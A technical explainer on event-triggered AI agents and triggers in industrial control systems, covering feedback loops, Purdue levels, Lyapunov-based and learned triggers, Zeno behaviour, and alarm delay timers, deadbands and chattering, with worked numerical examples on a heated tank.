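# Event-triggered autonomy in AI agents for control systems

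## What a trigger is in a control system

A control system is the equipment and software that keeps a physical process, such as filling a tank or moving power through a grid, close to the state its operators want. Engineers call such systems operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology used in offices. Researchers have begun to attach AI agents to these systems. An agent here is software that interprets the state of a system, chooses an action, and either carries it out or proposes it to a person.

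A trigger is the condition or request that makes an idle agent start working, such as a water level passing a limit, a pump starting to vibrate in an unfamiliar way, or an operator typing an instruction. An agent that makes good decisions still fails if its trigger never fires or fires every few seconds.

### The feedback loop and the equipment around it

An imaginary plant has one heated water tank. Water enters through a valve at the top, and a pump draws it out at the bottom. Steam running through a coil inside the tank warms the water. The operators want the water level at 5.0 m and the temperature at 60 °C. These target values are called setpoints.

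A sensor measures the water level and sends it to a controller, a small computer that compares it with 5.0 m and calculates how far to open the inlet valve. The valve is an actuator, a part that physically changes the process. If the level drops, the controller opens the valve further, more water comes in, the sensor registers the rise, and the controller eases the valve back. Engineers call this a feedback loop, or closed loop, because the result of each adjustment returns as the next measurement. Another loop holds the temperature by moving the steam valve. The pump also has a vibration sensor that records readings, but no controller acts on them.

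The two loops disturb each other, because a wide-open inlet valve lets in cold water and lowers the temperature. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar layout in *From Detection to Action*, a test of AI agents that respond to plant faults. Their chemical reactor has three interacting loops, for inlet flow, level and temperature.

Loops can also be nested. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes loops that supply the setpoint for other loops, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. An agent can therefore change a setpoint and let the faster loop underneath control the valve, as the agents in the simulated reactor do.

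In most plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a stored program and drives actuators. A supervisory system collects readings from the PLCs, displays them to operators and sends new setpoints back to the PLCs. When it covers sites spread over a wide area, engineers call it SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A separate protection system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and forces the process into a safe state when a measurement crosses a predetermined limit. In the tank plant, it would close a separate shut-off valve before the water overflowed. Designers often keep the protection system independent so that a failure of ordinary control cannot disable it, although NIST notes that some newer protection systems exchange data with the control system.

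The Purdue model sorts all this equipment into numbered levels, from the hardware that touches the process up to the company's business network. The levels are useful for describing where an agent may be placed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies use them this way in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

| Purdue level | Equipment | In the tank plant | AI uses listed by CISA |
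|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level, temperature and vibration sensors; valves; pump | Source of data for models |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC that runs the two loops | Small trained models that detect anomalies or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator's screen | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Archive of vibration readings | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
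| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Production orders | Agents and language models that improve workflows or analyse plant data |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3, while large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, typically stay at Levels 4 and 5. Research prototypes have already used language models at lower levels. Those in the simulated reactor adjust the setpoints of running loops, which is roughly Level 2 work. An agent's level limits what it can reach. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so a device at Level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at Level 2 or below. Under those rules, an agent on the business network could not send commands directly to the tank's PLC.

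### Automata and autonomous systems

The tank's level loop runs for months without anyone touching it, yet few engineers would call it autonomous. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Stuttgart, Xia (2026) distinguishes automatons from autonomous systems by how they arrive at their behaviour. An automaton follows prewritten rules in closed, predictable surroundings, while an autonomous system handles open, partly unpredictable inputs by interpreting its context and reasoning at run time towards an objective. Xia treats the two as mutually exclusive kinds of automation.

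By this test the level loop is an automaton. A program would count as autonomous if it detected that the level was rising despite a command to close the inlet valve, checked the maintenance log and inferred that the valve was stuck. Its autonomy would still be limited, because Xia treats autonomy as a property that designers deliberately give to a component within a defined role.

Some equipment is hard to classify. Once trained, a small neural network in a PLC performs the same arithmetic on every reading, like an automaton, but no engineer wrote the rule it applies. Calling equipment "AI" does not help classify it, because CISA counts even ladder logic, a traditional way to program PLCs, as non-learning AI, though it aims its advice at machine learning, language models and agents.

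The distinction is more useful as a guide to where run-time reasoning is worth using. Xia concludes that conventional PLC rules remain more efficient and reliable for simple, repetitive tasks with few operating scenarios. Holding a tank level at 5.0 m, for example, doesn't require a language model. Reasoning is useful in rare situations, such as a stuck valve, a worn pump and an urgent order on the same afternoon, because plant states and tasks can combine in more ways than anyone can write rules for.

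### Six steps from event to action

Between an event in the plant and the movement of a valve lie six steps: signal, condition, wake-up, decision, permission, and actuation with reset.

The signal is whatever reaches the software, such as a sensor reading, an alarm or a person's message. It may need to be translated before an agent can use it. On the laboratory production line in the Stuttgart dissertation, software converts changes in raw sensor values into time-stamped sentences, for example reporting that a workpiece has reached a certain holder. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of event that concern its role.

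The condition is a yes-or-no test on the signal, such as whether the level is above its limit or whether the vibration looks unlike last month's. A yes leads to the wake-up, which should be a separate step because it takes time and money. According to Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, language models are two to four orders of magnitude slower and more expensive than the small models that run close to sensors. Calling one at every reading is infeasible. In Wang's design, a small neural network therefore processes every reading, other code turns its output into a measure of risk, and the language model receives the recent history only when that measure reaches a threshold.

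The next step is deciding what to do. Vyas and colleagues divide this decision between two language-model agents. One selects the operating state the plant should move to, and the other selects the commands or setpoints that will take it there.

Permission determines whether the chosen action may go ahead. In the same system, a simulation first tests the action on a model of the faulty plant. Ordinary code then checks the result against operating limits, recovery time and interlocks, which block unsafe combinations of actions. The code either approves the action or returns it with the reasons for refusal. If it approves no action within a set time, the safety system takes over.

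Actuation sends the approved command to the equipment. Reset, the easiest part to overlook, makes the trigger ready to fire again. Any effective action disturbs the process, and the disturbance can look like a new fault. For example, if the agent lowers a tank's temperature setpoint from 60 °C to 55 °C but the monitor still compares readings with 60 °C, the agent's own change would soon trigger it again. Vyas and colleagues address this with a rule that expected transient deviations after an approved action do not count as new faults unless they violate a hard safety limit.

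Keeping the steps separate helps locate the fault when something goes wrong. In one of Xia's test cases, a conveyor failed to move forward, and the correct response was to alert a supervisor. The language model instead ordered the conveyor to run in reverse because this might clear a jam. The model had received the right event at the right time, so the fault was in its decision, and a better trigger would not have prevented it.

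### Where autonomy enters

Designers can decide separately whether the condition, the decision and the permission each involve judgement at run time. A safety trip, which is an automatic shutdown by a protection system, involves none because its limit, response and permission to act are all set in advance.

A trigger can be a fixed condition even when the agent it starts has wide latitude. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) concerns machines that process a continuous sheet of material as it winds from one roll to another. The framework's monitor uses a single formula to check whether performance has moved away from its baseline by more than twice the baseline's normal variability. If it has, a language-model agent weighs hypotheses such as bearing wear, belt slippage, sensor drift or a change in the material, gives each a degree of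 confidence, and separates faults that a control adjustment can correct from faults that need a mechanic.

The reverse arrangement is also possible. The small models that CISA places in PLCs can classify local readings as normal or abnormal, and a designer can tie that classification to one fixed response, such as closing a valve. Operators then know exactly what will happen when the trigger fires, but they may find it much harder to predict when it will fire.

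Wang's design loosens the condition in another way. The threshold can change after each call to the language model, partly in response to the model's diagnosis, so each diagnosis can affect how easily the agent is triggered later.

Vyas and colleagues let only fixed checks approve a proposal, though a language model may help explain to the planning agents why one failed. A designer could instead have a person or another model approve proposals. Using a model removes the only fixed barrier between a free decision and the valve, so it requires far more of the models than leaving only the decision free.

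Some systems detect a condition automatically but leave people to decide on the response and carry it out. NIST gives the example of a sensor that detects high temperature in a server room, after which staff in a control centre switch on an auxiliary air conditioner.

### Three kinds of trigger, and the clock

A threshold trigger fires when a measured quantity crosses a limit. For example, the tank's designers might set the agent to wake at 5.5 m. If the inlet valve sticks half open, the water keeps rising even though the level loop commands the valve to close, and the trigger fires at 5.5 m. The trigger indicates only that the level is high. The agent has to compare the valve command with the rising water, infer that the valve is stuck, and propose a faster pump speed to drain the excess.

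An anomaly trigger fires when data differ from a statistical or learned model of normal behaviour. Suppose every gauge in the control room reads as it should, with the level at 5.0 m, the temperature at 60 °C, and the strength of the pump's vibration well within its permitted range. The rhythm of the vibration, however, has changed and matches nothing in the past months of recordings. A detector trained on those recordings flags the difference. The agent identifies a worn bearing as a possible cause and proposes an inspection.

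A human-initiated trigger is a request, an approval or a stop command from a person. For example, an operator might ask the agent to cool the tank to 55 °C before a cleaning job. No measurement of the water could have prompted this request, because the reason for it is the work schedule. People can also intervene later, by approving a setpoint the agent has proposed or by stopping a change already under way.

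An anomaly trigger is usually a kind of threshold trigger, because the detector produces a score and the trigger fires when the score passes a limit. Wang shows that many families of trigger fit this form, in which the trigger computes a measure of risk from the history of readings and fires when it reaches a threshold. In practice, threshold and anomaly triggers differ in where the number comes from. An operator can check a level of 5.5 m against a gauge on the side of the tank, but to check an anomaly score, they have to trust or examine the model of normal behavior that produced it.

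The alternative to all three is a time-triggered agent, which wakes at fixed times, for instance every 15 minutes, whatever the state of the system. Its workload is easy to plan, and a missed check-in is a sign of trouble. But most of its checks will find nothing to do, and a valve that sticks one minute after a check could overfill the tank during the 14 minutes before the next one. An event-triggered agent can respond much sooner and otherwise stays idle. Its weakness is that a lack of events is ambiguous, since a healthy plant and a dead sensor may both produce none.

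Plants commonly combine the two. In one SCADA layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at set intervals (for example, every 5 or 60 seconds) and also monitors for priority interrupts from field alarm systems. Many event-triggered agents also depend on a clock: the software samples the level at regular intervals, tests the condition on each sample, and wakes the agent only when the condition is met. If the tank's level reading arrives every 60 seconds and no separate alarm cuts in, the agent may start work on the stuck valve up to a minute late, however fast it reasons.

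## Threshold triggers that act on deviation from a target

The simplest threshold trigger fires when a measurement has moved a set distance from its setpoint. A periodic trigger instead fires at fixed time intervals. A fair comparison measures how closely each one holds the process to its target with the same number of corrections. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, calculated this exactly for one simple process.

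### The clock and the threshold compared

Their process is an integrator, meaning that its state is the running total of whatever flows in, as the water in a tank is. In symbols:

dx = u dt + dv

Here x is the deviation from the target, u is the controller's correction, and v is a random disturbance known as a Wiener process. Without correction, the variance of x (the average squared deviation) grows by 1 per unit of time.

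The event-based controller does nothing while x lies between −d and d. When x reaches either limit, the controller applies an impulse, an instantaneous correction that returns x to zero. Between impulses, x² grows on average as fast as t, the time since the last reset. Since x² equals d² when the controller fires, the average time between impulses is also d².

The deviation starts each cycle at zero and is reset when it reaches either limit, −d or d. Over many cycles, its probability density approaches a triangle, f(x) = (d − |x|)/d², which peaks at the target and falls to zero at the limits. Averaging x² over this density gives a variance of d²/6.

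The periodic controller measures x every h units of time and holds a constant correction until the next measurement. With the best choice of correction, the variance of x is (3+√3)h/6, or about 0.79h. Setting h = d² makes the two controllers' average rates equal. The event-based variance is then h/6, so the periodic variance is 3+√3, or about 4.7, times as large. The periodic controller would have to measure about 4.7 times as often to hold the process equally close to its target.

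Some of this advantage comes from the impulses, which remove a deviation at once, whereas a held correction takes a whole period. Åström and Bernhardsson therefore gave the periodic controller impulses too. Its variance then climbs from zero to h in each period and averages h/2, which is still three times the event-based figure. Timing therefore accounts for a factor of 3 and the impulses for a factor of about 1.6. With h = d², about 68% of the periodic impulses are wasted on deviations still inside the limits, and the other 32% come when the deviation is already beyond them.

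Suppose that uneven demand in the tank plant adds 1 cm² of variance to the water level each minute, and that d is 2 cm.

| Method | Average time between corrections | Variance of level | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse when the level is 2 cm off | 4 min | 0.67 cm² | 0.8 cm |
| Impulse on a clock | 4 min | 2.00 cm² | 1.4 cm |
| Held correction on a clock | 4 min | 3.15 cm² | 1.8 cm |

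No valve can add or remove water instantly, so a real tank would not reach 0.67 cm². The figure also assumes that the trigger fires at the exact moment of crossing. For software that checks the level every hₐ minutes, Åström and Bernhardsson give an approximate variance of d²(1/6 + (5/6)·hₐ/(hₐ + d²)). Checking once a second raises the variance only slightly, to 0.68 cm². Checking once every 60 seconds doubles it to 1.33 cm², which is still well below the variance with either clock.

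The advantage is greater for unstable processes, which move away from their target if left alone, especially when corrections are far apart. An unreliable network can reverse this advantage. In the lectures *Event-triggered and Self-triggered Control*, Johansson (2013) considers a sensor that reports over a wireless link each time the deviation passes another multiple of d. Periodic sensors can avoid collisions between messages by taking turns in reserved time slots. If a fraction p of the event-triggered messages is lost, the event-based variance rises to d²(1+5p)/(6(1−p)), which is higher than the periodic variance of d²/2 once p exceeds one quarter.

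### Triggers built on a Lyapunov function

Most plants have several interacting variables, and no single impulse can return all of them to target. In 2007 the control theorist Paulo Tabuada published a design for such plants. It starts from an ordinary continuous controller and determines how long each command can be held before it needs updating.

*Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus* (Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés, 2017) explains that the designer needs a control law and a Lyapunov function in advance. The control law u = k(x) gives a command for every state x and is known to bring the plant to its target. The Lyapunov function V(x) measures distance from the target and is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Under continuous control, V always falls, which proves that the plant approaches its target.

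The event-triggered version samples the state at time tᵢ and holds the command k(x(tᵢ)) until the next sample. Meanwhile the plant moves on, and the sample goes out of date by the error e(t) = x(tᵢ) − x(t). Chu, Huang and Sun (2020), in *Event triggering control for dynamical systems with designable minimum inter-event time*, write the effect on V as:

dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + γ(|e|)

The term α(|x|) is the rate at which up-to-date control would pull V down, and it is larger far from the target. The term γ(|e|) is the most that out-of-date information can push V up, and it is zero just after a sample. Tabuada's rule is to take a new sample as soon as

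γ(|e|) ≥ σα(|x|)

where σ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Until the trigger fires, V falls at a rate of at least (1−σ)α(|x|). A larger σ allows more error between updates, but guarantees only a slower approach to the target.

Suppose the tank's controller removes a tenth of the deviation per minute, so u = −0.1x. With V = x²/2 and σ = 0.5, the rule is to update when |e| reaches half of |x|. If the level starts 6 cm too high, the controller lowers it by 0.6 cm a minute. After 3 minutes 20 seconds, the level is 4 cm too high, the error is 2 cm, and the trigger fires. The controller now lowers the level by 0.4 cm a minute, and the trigger fires again 3 minutes 20 seconds later, when the level is 2.67 cm too high.

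Such regular firing is a feature of this very simple example. Postoyan, Sanfelice and Heemels write in *Explaining the “mystery” of periodicity in inter-transmission times* that engineers generally have very little information about when an event-triggered controller will transmit. A proof that V falls therefore doesn't help engineers plan the load on a network or processor.

### Zeno behaviour

The rule has a weakness near the target, because the permitted error shrinks along with the deviation. Suppose the tank also has a leak that lowers the level by 1 mm a minute. The level again starts 6 cm too high, and the trigger fires each time the deviation has shrunk by a third, at 4 cm, 2.67 cm, 1.78 cm and so on. Without the leak, the level would fall ever more slowly and the firings would stay evenly spaced, but the leak keeps the level falling by at least 1 mm a minute, so the shrinking steps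 take less and less time. The trigger would have to fire infinitely many times within 18 minutes, before the level reached its target.

When a trigger fires infinitely many times in a finite period, engineers call it Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher's paradox in which Achilles must cover infinitely many shrinking distances to catch a tortoise. No computer can keep up with such a trigger, and the equations do not define what the plant does after the moment at which the firings accumulate.

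Ruling out Zeno behaviour is not enough to make a controller usable, as Nowzari and colleagues show with three sequences of intervals:

- If the nth interval is 1/n² minutes, infinitely many intervals add up to only π²/6, or about 1.64 minutes. This is Zeno behaviour.
- If the nth interval is 1/n minutes, the total grows without limit, so there is no Zeno behaviour. But the thousandth interval lasts 60 milliseconds, and later ones shrink towards zero.
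- If the nth interval is c + 1/n minutes, with c greater than zero, no interval is ever shorter than c.

Hardware has limited speed, so it can run a controller only if the intervals between events are always longer than some positive c. This lower bound is called the minimum inter-event time.

Tabuada's rule has a minimum inter-event time when nothing disturbs the plant and the functions in the proof are smooth enough. For the tank without a leak, this time is 3 minutes 20 seconds. But Borgers and Heemels (2014), in *Event-separation properties of event-triggered control systems*, found that arbitrarily small disturbances or measurement noise can remove the guarantee for several popular triggers. Ghodrat and Marquez (2019), in *Event-Triggered Design with Guaranteed Minimum Inter-Event Times and L_p Performance*, trace the problem to thresholds that depend only on the size of the state. Such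 a threshold is zero when the plant is at its target, but a disturbance still makes the error grow there. Sensor noise has a similar effect. With the tank exactly at 5.0 m, a 1 mm flicker in the reading exceeds the permitted error.

Giving each unit its own trigger adds another difficulty. Nowzari and colleagues discuss networks of agents that must agree on a common value, each deciding for itself when to update. One agent may already match its neighbours while the rest of the network is still changing. Its threshold is then zero, so it must update continuously as soon as a neighbour's value changes. A guarantee for one central trigger therefore does not extend to a group of local ones.

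### Ways to keep firings apart

Designers can restore a minimum interval in several ways. The examples below apply each one to the leaking tank, with the interval set to 60 seconds where the designer can choose it.

| Remedy | Rule for the tank | Shortest interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | Update when the error reaches half the deviation plus 2 mm | 100 s with this leak | The proof brings the level only near its target |
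| Enforced waiting time | Ignore the condition for 60 s after each update | 60 s | Close to the target, the trigger acts much like a clock |
| Periodic checking | Test the condition every 60 s | 60 s | The controller may respond up to 60 s late |
| Self-triggering | At each update, calculate the time of the next one | Chosen in advance | No measurements between updates |

The offset works because it keeps the permitted error above zero at the target. It guarantees a minimum interval between events only for disturbances up to a known size. The random disturbance in the 1999 comparison has no size limit, so even a fixed threshold of 2 cm has no minimum interval there. The tank's impulses come every 4 minutes on average, but about 9% of them follow the previous one within a minute.

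An enforced waiting time guarantees a minimum interval between updates, whatever the disturbance. It has to be short enough for the old command to remain safe. A 60-second wait meets this condition in a tank that could otherwise go more than three minutes without an update. However, Ghodrat and Marquez point out that the method mostly reduces to periodic sampling near the target. The permitted error there is so small that it has usually been exceeded by the end of each wait, so the controller updates most often when updates are least needed. Alarm systems use deadbands and delay timers to handle a related problem, a signal that hovers around its limit.

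Periodic checking, called periodic event-triggered control, suits plant computers because they already read their sensors at fixed times. A self-triggered controller doesn't need to monitor the condition because it uses a model of the plant to predict how long the current command will remain adequate. It leaves the sensor and the network idle until then. But if the inlet valve sticks one second after an update, the controller will not detect the fault until the next scheduled measurement.

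Chu and colleagues propose a countdown instead. A variable Z starts at a chosen value Z̄ after each update and falls at a rate that depends on the deviation and the error. The trigger fires when Z reaches zero. Z cannot fall faster than b(1+Z)² + ε, where b depends on the plant and ε is a small number that the designer sets. Each countdown therefore has a minimum length that does not depend on the state and that holds even under disturbances that would make Tabuada's rule fail. This minimum cannot exceed 1/b, however large Z̄ is, although Chu and colleagues describe it as freely designable. If a plant reacts strongly to errors, b is large and the designer has little choice over the minimum.

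### Learned controllers and triggers

All these proofs require a known model of the plant, a control law that stabilises it, and usually a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply the command can change when the state changes slightly. Researchers have applied machine learning to event-triggered control since at least 2018, partly to learn some of this from data.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Event-Triggered Control with Optimal Scheduling*, kept the known model but trained neural networks to supply the control law and the Lyapunov function, with a penalty for short intervals between firings. They tested two versions on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables. These fired 20 and 13 times on average, compared with 69 for the competing method that fired least and 1,602 for a neural controller trained only for stability. Firing less often can reduce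 accuracy. On a model with 100 variables, one version fired only twice but had a mean squared error of 1.66, while the other fired 11 times and had an error of almost zero.

Training covers only a finite number of states, so it cannot show that V falls everywhere else, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore add a formula that corrects the learned command wherever it would violate the stability condition, and their guarantee relies on this correction rather than the training. Their theory also links the minimum interval to how gently the command varies with the state, because a command that varies gently stays adequate for longer. They leave noisy plants to future work.

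*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) trained a self-triggered controller to choose both a command and the time until the next one. In simulation, its average intervals were longer than those of a classical self-triggered controller by a factor of 1.91 for an inverted pendulum, 1.45 for a cart that balances a pole, and 3.51 for a drone moving in a vertical plane. A standard controller acting at fixed intervals of roughly the same average length lost control of all three systems, typically within 1.1 to 2.4 seconds. The result agrees with the 1999 analysis that timing matters more than the number of corrections.

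The comparison with the classical trigger is less favourable to the learned controller than those ratios suggest, because the two controllers were not equally accurate. Accumulated over the whole run, the deviation in the pendulum's angle was 23 times as large under the learned controller as under the classical one, and the deviation in the drone's horizontal position was more than 16 times as large. All the runs were stable, but deviations this large would be unacceptable in a plant with a narrow permitted range, even if the controller sent fewer messages.

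Haroon and colleagues added a separate safety check to the learned controller. Before each command takes effect, the check uses a simplified model to predict the next state. If the prediction crosses a limit, a conventional controller takes over and the next update comes after the shortest permitted interval. When the researchers replaced this override with a penalty during training, the violation rate reached 35% on the drone, and the intervals became shorter on all three systems. The mathematical guarantee for the backup controller covers only plants that should settle at a known resting state and behave almost linearly around it. It did not hold for a more complex drone with 12 state variables at the chosen minimum interval. The learned controller still flew that drone without any overrides in the tests, but this result applies only to the simulated conditions.

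A learned trigger can also determine when to repeat a computationally demanding calculation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Enhanced Event-Triggered Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) applies one to a soft robotic arm moved by cables. The trigger reduced how often the controller solved its optimisation problem, with comparable tracking accuracy. But the test used the same circular path as training, so it gives little evidence of how the trigger would handle unfamiliar movements.

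Other work does not need an exact model. *Data-Driven Co-Design of Event-Triggered and Sparse Control* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives event-triggered controllers directly from noisy recordings, for linear plants with noise inside known bounds. *Event-Triggered Practical Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) covers nonlinear plants. Its trigger is based on the difference between the held command and the one the learned controller would now give, and includes the error accumulated since the last firing. "Practical" in the title means that the plant settles near its target, not necessarily on it.

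Slow computation is a further complication for any agent that takes time to respond. Dai, Lederer and colleagues (2026), in *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays*, place a learning model on a remote computer. The model can't take in new data until it has finished its current calculation. They cite calculation times of 40 and 200 milliseconds for two fast learning methods, while some robots take a new reading every millisecond. They use separate triggers for updating the command and updating the model, and prove that the tracking error is bounded and that Zeno behaviour doesn't occur. Their proof assumes a control law with known Lipschitz constants and a suitable Lyapunov function, and it ignores noise in the measured state.

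### Agents without a fixed control law

In all of these designs, a fixed rule determines the command from the measured state and whatever the software has learned about the plant. A language-model agent has no such rule, and its answer may also depend on the wording of its instructions, the events listed in its prompt, and the random choice of words as it writes. The same tank level can therefore lead to different commands.

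This undermines the central step of Tabuada's argument. The term γ(|e|) limits the difference between the command in force and the one that k(x) would give for the current state. Without k(x), there is no such difference to limit. Triggering the agent still sets e to zero, but nothing guarantees that the new command will make V fall. An agent also has no Lipschitz constant, since a slight change in its input can switch it to the opposite action. In Xia's test, for example, a language model ordered a stalled conveyor into reverse. A threshold trigger can still reduce how often such an agent runs, but it can't make the plant stable.

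One way to recover a guarantee is to test each command the agent proposes. *Physics-Based Communication Compression via Lyapunov-Weighted Event-Triggered Control* (2025) describes a "Lyapunov Safety Gate" that accepts a neural network's command only if the command meets a Lyapunov condition. For small enough σ, the stability proof then holds whatever the network proposes. The same test could screen an agent's commands, because it needs only the command, the state and a linear model of the plant. The guarantee would depend on the accuracy of that model and on a fallback controller that can stabilise the plant when the test rejects a command.

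The agent can instead change only setpoints and leave the valve to a conventional loop. The loop's stability proof then applies while the setpoint stays constant, but each change moves the target, so V jumps. A tank loop that removes deviation at a rate of a tenth per minute takes about 23 minutes to complete 90% of a setpoint change. An agent that moved the setpoint every 5 minutes could keep the level from ever settling, even though the loop is stable. The agent therefore needs its own minimum inter-event time, based on how quickly the loop settles.

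## Alarm limits and safety trips

Industrial plants have used threshold triggers for decades, as alarms and safety trips. An alarm alerts a person, who decides what to do. A safety trip shuts equipment down automatically. Engineers have studied closely how often each goes wrong, and the same calculations apply when a limit activates an AI agent instead of alerting an operator.

### False alarms, missed alarms and delay

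Suppose the water in the tank is at its setpoint of 60 °C and the alarm limit is 63 °C. The sensor takes one reading a second, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the noise is normally distributed, each reading has a 0.00135 probability of exceeding 63 °C. A day contains 86,400 readings, so about 117 of them exceed the limit even though the water is still at 60 °C. An agent that woke at each of these readings would start work unnecessarily about once every 12 minutes.

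In 2011, Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, judged alarms by three measures:

- The false alarm rate is the probability that the alarm is on while the process is normal.
- The missed alarm rate is the probability that the alarm is off during a fault.
- The average alarm delay is the mean time between the start of a fault and the alarm.

For the tank, the false alarm rate is 0.135%. Suppose a fault in the steam valve shifts the water to 64 °C. Each reading now has an 84% chance of exceeding 63 °C, so the missed alarm rate is 16%. A fault missed on one reading can still be caught on the next, which arrives a second later. On average, the alarm comes on at sample 1.2, counting the first sample after the shift as one. Adnan and colleagues count that sample as zero, so their formula gives 0.2.

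Moving the limit reduces one kind of error and increases the other. At 62 °C, the alarm would miss only 2% of readings during the fault but would go off falsely about 1,900 times a day. At 65 °C, it would go off falsely once in 40 days but would take 6.3 samples to detect the fault.

### Delay timers, filters and deadbands

A delay timer requires several readings in a row to cross the limit before the alarm comes on. Adnan and colleagues describe it as a Markov chain, a set of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. With a three-sample timer, the alarm can be in the states "no readings above the limit", "one", "two" and "on". Each reading above the limit moves it forward one state, and a reading below the limit sends it back to the start. If each reading is above the limit with probability q, the average number of samples before a timer of n samples switches the alarm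 on is:

(1 − qⁿ) / (qⁿ(1 − q))

The formula gives both the delay in detecting a fault and the time until a false alarm. During the fault, q is 0.84 and a three-sample timer takes 4.3 samples. At 60 °C, q is 0.00135 and the same timer takes about 407 million samples, or 13 years.

A filter smooths the readings before the comparison. Averaging the last three, for example, reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 °C to 0.58 °C, but a real change takes three samples to show fully.

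| Rule for switching on | False alarms at 60 °C | Average samples to detect 64 °C |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 62 °C | About 1,900 a day | 1.0 |
| One reading above 63 °C | 117 a day | 1.2 |
| One reading above 65 °C | One in 40 days | 6.3 |
| Two in a row above 63 °C | One in 6 days | 2.6 |
| Three in a row above 63 °C | One in 13 years | 4.3 |
| Average of three above 63 °C | One in 4 months | 2.8 |

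The three-sample timer is better than the 65 °C limit on both measures, so raising the limit is a poor way to silence a noisy alarm.

A timer that only delays switching on would leave the alarm off for 40% of the fault, compared with 16% without a timer. Any single reading below 63 °C would switch the alarm off, and it would need three high readings in a row to come back on. Also requiring three low readings in a row before the alarm clears reduces the time off to 1.4%. The clearing rule matters for an agent because an alarm that clears and returns may wake it again for the same fault.

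A deadband uses two limits, a higher one to switch the alarm on and a lower one to clear it. Suppose the upper limit is 63 °C and the water settles at that temperature. Half the readings are above the limit, and an alarm with a single limit would come on about 15 times a minute. If the alarm clears only below 61 °C, it comes on 1.3 times a minute, and if it clears only below 60 °C, about 5 times an hour. But a deadband barely reduces the 117 false alarms a day at 60 °C, because the reading after a false crossing is usually low enough to clear the alarm. A designer also can't keep widening the deadband, because an alarm that cleared only below 55 °C would stay on for an average of 40 days after the water had returned to 60 °C.

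Adnan and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing the timer. The designer sets maximum values for the two error rates and the delay, then finds the shortest timer that meets both error limits and the longest that meets the delay limit. In their example, limiting false alarms to 4% and missed alarms to 3% requires a timer of at least four samples, and limiting the delay to six samples requires a timer of at most four. However, the example mistakenly uses error rates for faulty data with a standard deviation of 2 but delays for a variance of 2, which is a standard deviation of 1.4. With a standard deviation of 2 throughout, the four-sample timer would have a delay of about seven samples, which exceeds the limit of six.

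An ordinary timer also waits just as long for a large jump as for a small one. In 2015, Zang, Yang and Huang added a second, more extreme limit that triggers the alarm immediately, in *Design and Analysis of Improved Alarm Delay-Timers*. In their simulation of a three-sample timer, this and a matching shortcut for clearing the alarm cut the average delay by 39% and both error rates from 2.7% to 2.0%. On the tank, an extra rule that triggers the alarm on any single reading above 66 °C would add one false alarm in about 32 years. It would almost always catch a jump to 70 °C on the first sample instead of the third.

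### Correlated noise and available time

The figure of 13 years assumes, as the Markov analysis does, that each reading's noise is independent of the last. Real temperature readings taken a second apart often have similar errors, for example because a swirl of warmer water stays around the sensor for several seconds. Suppose that after one reading above the limit, the next has a 50% chance of being above it too, which is roughly what happens when the noise in successive readings has a correlation of about 0.9. The same 117 readings a day would exceed 63 °C, but they would form about 58 separate crossings, and a quarter of these would last three samples or more. The three-sample timer would then give about 15 false alarms a day.

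A designer therefore needs to measure from plant records how long the noise lasts, and make the timer or filter longer than that. Taking readings more often doesn't help if the extra readings repeat the same error.

How long an alarm can be delayed depends on how fast the process moves. Suppose the tank has a safety trip at 70 °C, and a steam valve stuck open heats the water by 0.5 °C a minute. The water takes 14 minutes to go from 63 °C to 70 °C. If an operator needs 10 minutes to find and correct the cause, the alarm can come as late as 65 °C, so a delay of a few seconds, or even a minute, to reject noise does little harm. A fault that heated the water by 1 °C a second would need an automatic response, because 7 seconds is too short for a person and probably for an agent that has to call a large language model.

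### Chattering alarms and alarm floods

An alarm chatters when it switches on and off repeatedly in a short time. A common test is three or more activations within a minute, according to *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016). *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a coal-fired power plant in Shandong, China. One alarm compared the highest and lowest of 54 temperature readings, so it picked up noise from all the sensors. It came on 105 times in an hour, never for more than two seconds. The paper also cites an analysis of 75 alarm systems, in which chattering produced over 70% of all alarms on average.

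Chattering is the first of four causes that Wang and colleagues identify for overloaded alarm systems. Another is that alarms have become too easy to add. When each alarm needed its own hardware, engineers had to justify every one, and a process unit had about 30 to 50. With software, new alarms cost almost nothing, and one plant went from 150 to 14,000. The Shandong plant measured its main steam temperature with three sensors, each with its own high and low alarms, so one rise in temperature could set off three alarms.

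A third cause is that designers set limits for each measurement in isolation. At the same plant, a water pump set off a high-flow alarm because operators had demanded more water from it, and then a low-flow alarm because it had been switched off. The pump was working correctly both times. Both alarms would have been avoided if the limit had moved with the pump's electric current and the alarm had been inactive while the pump was off. A detector that learns how measurements normally vary together extends this idea.

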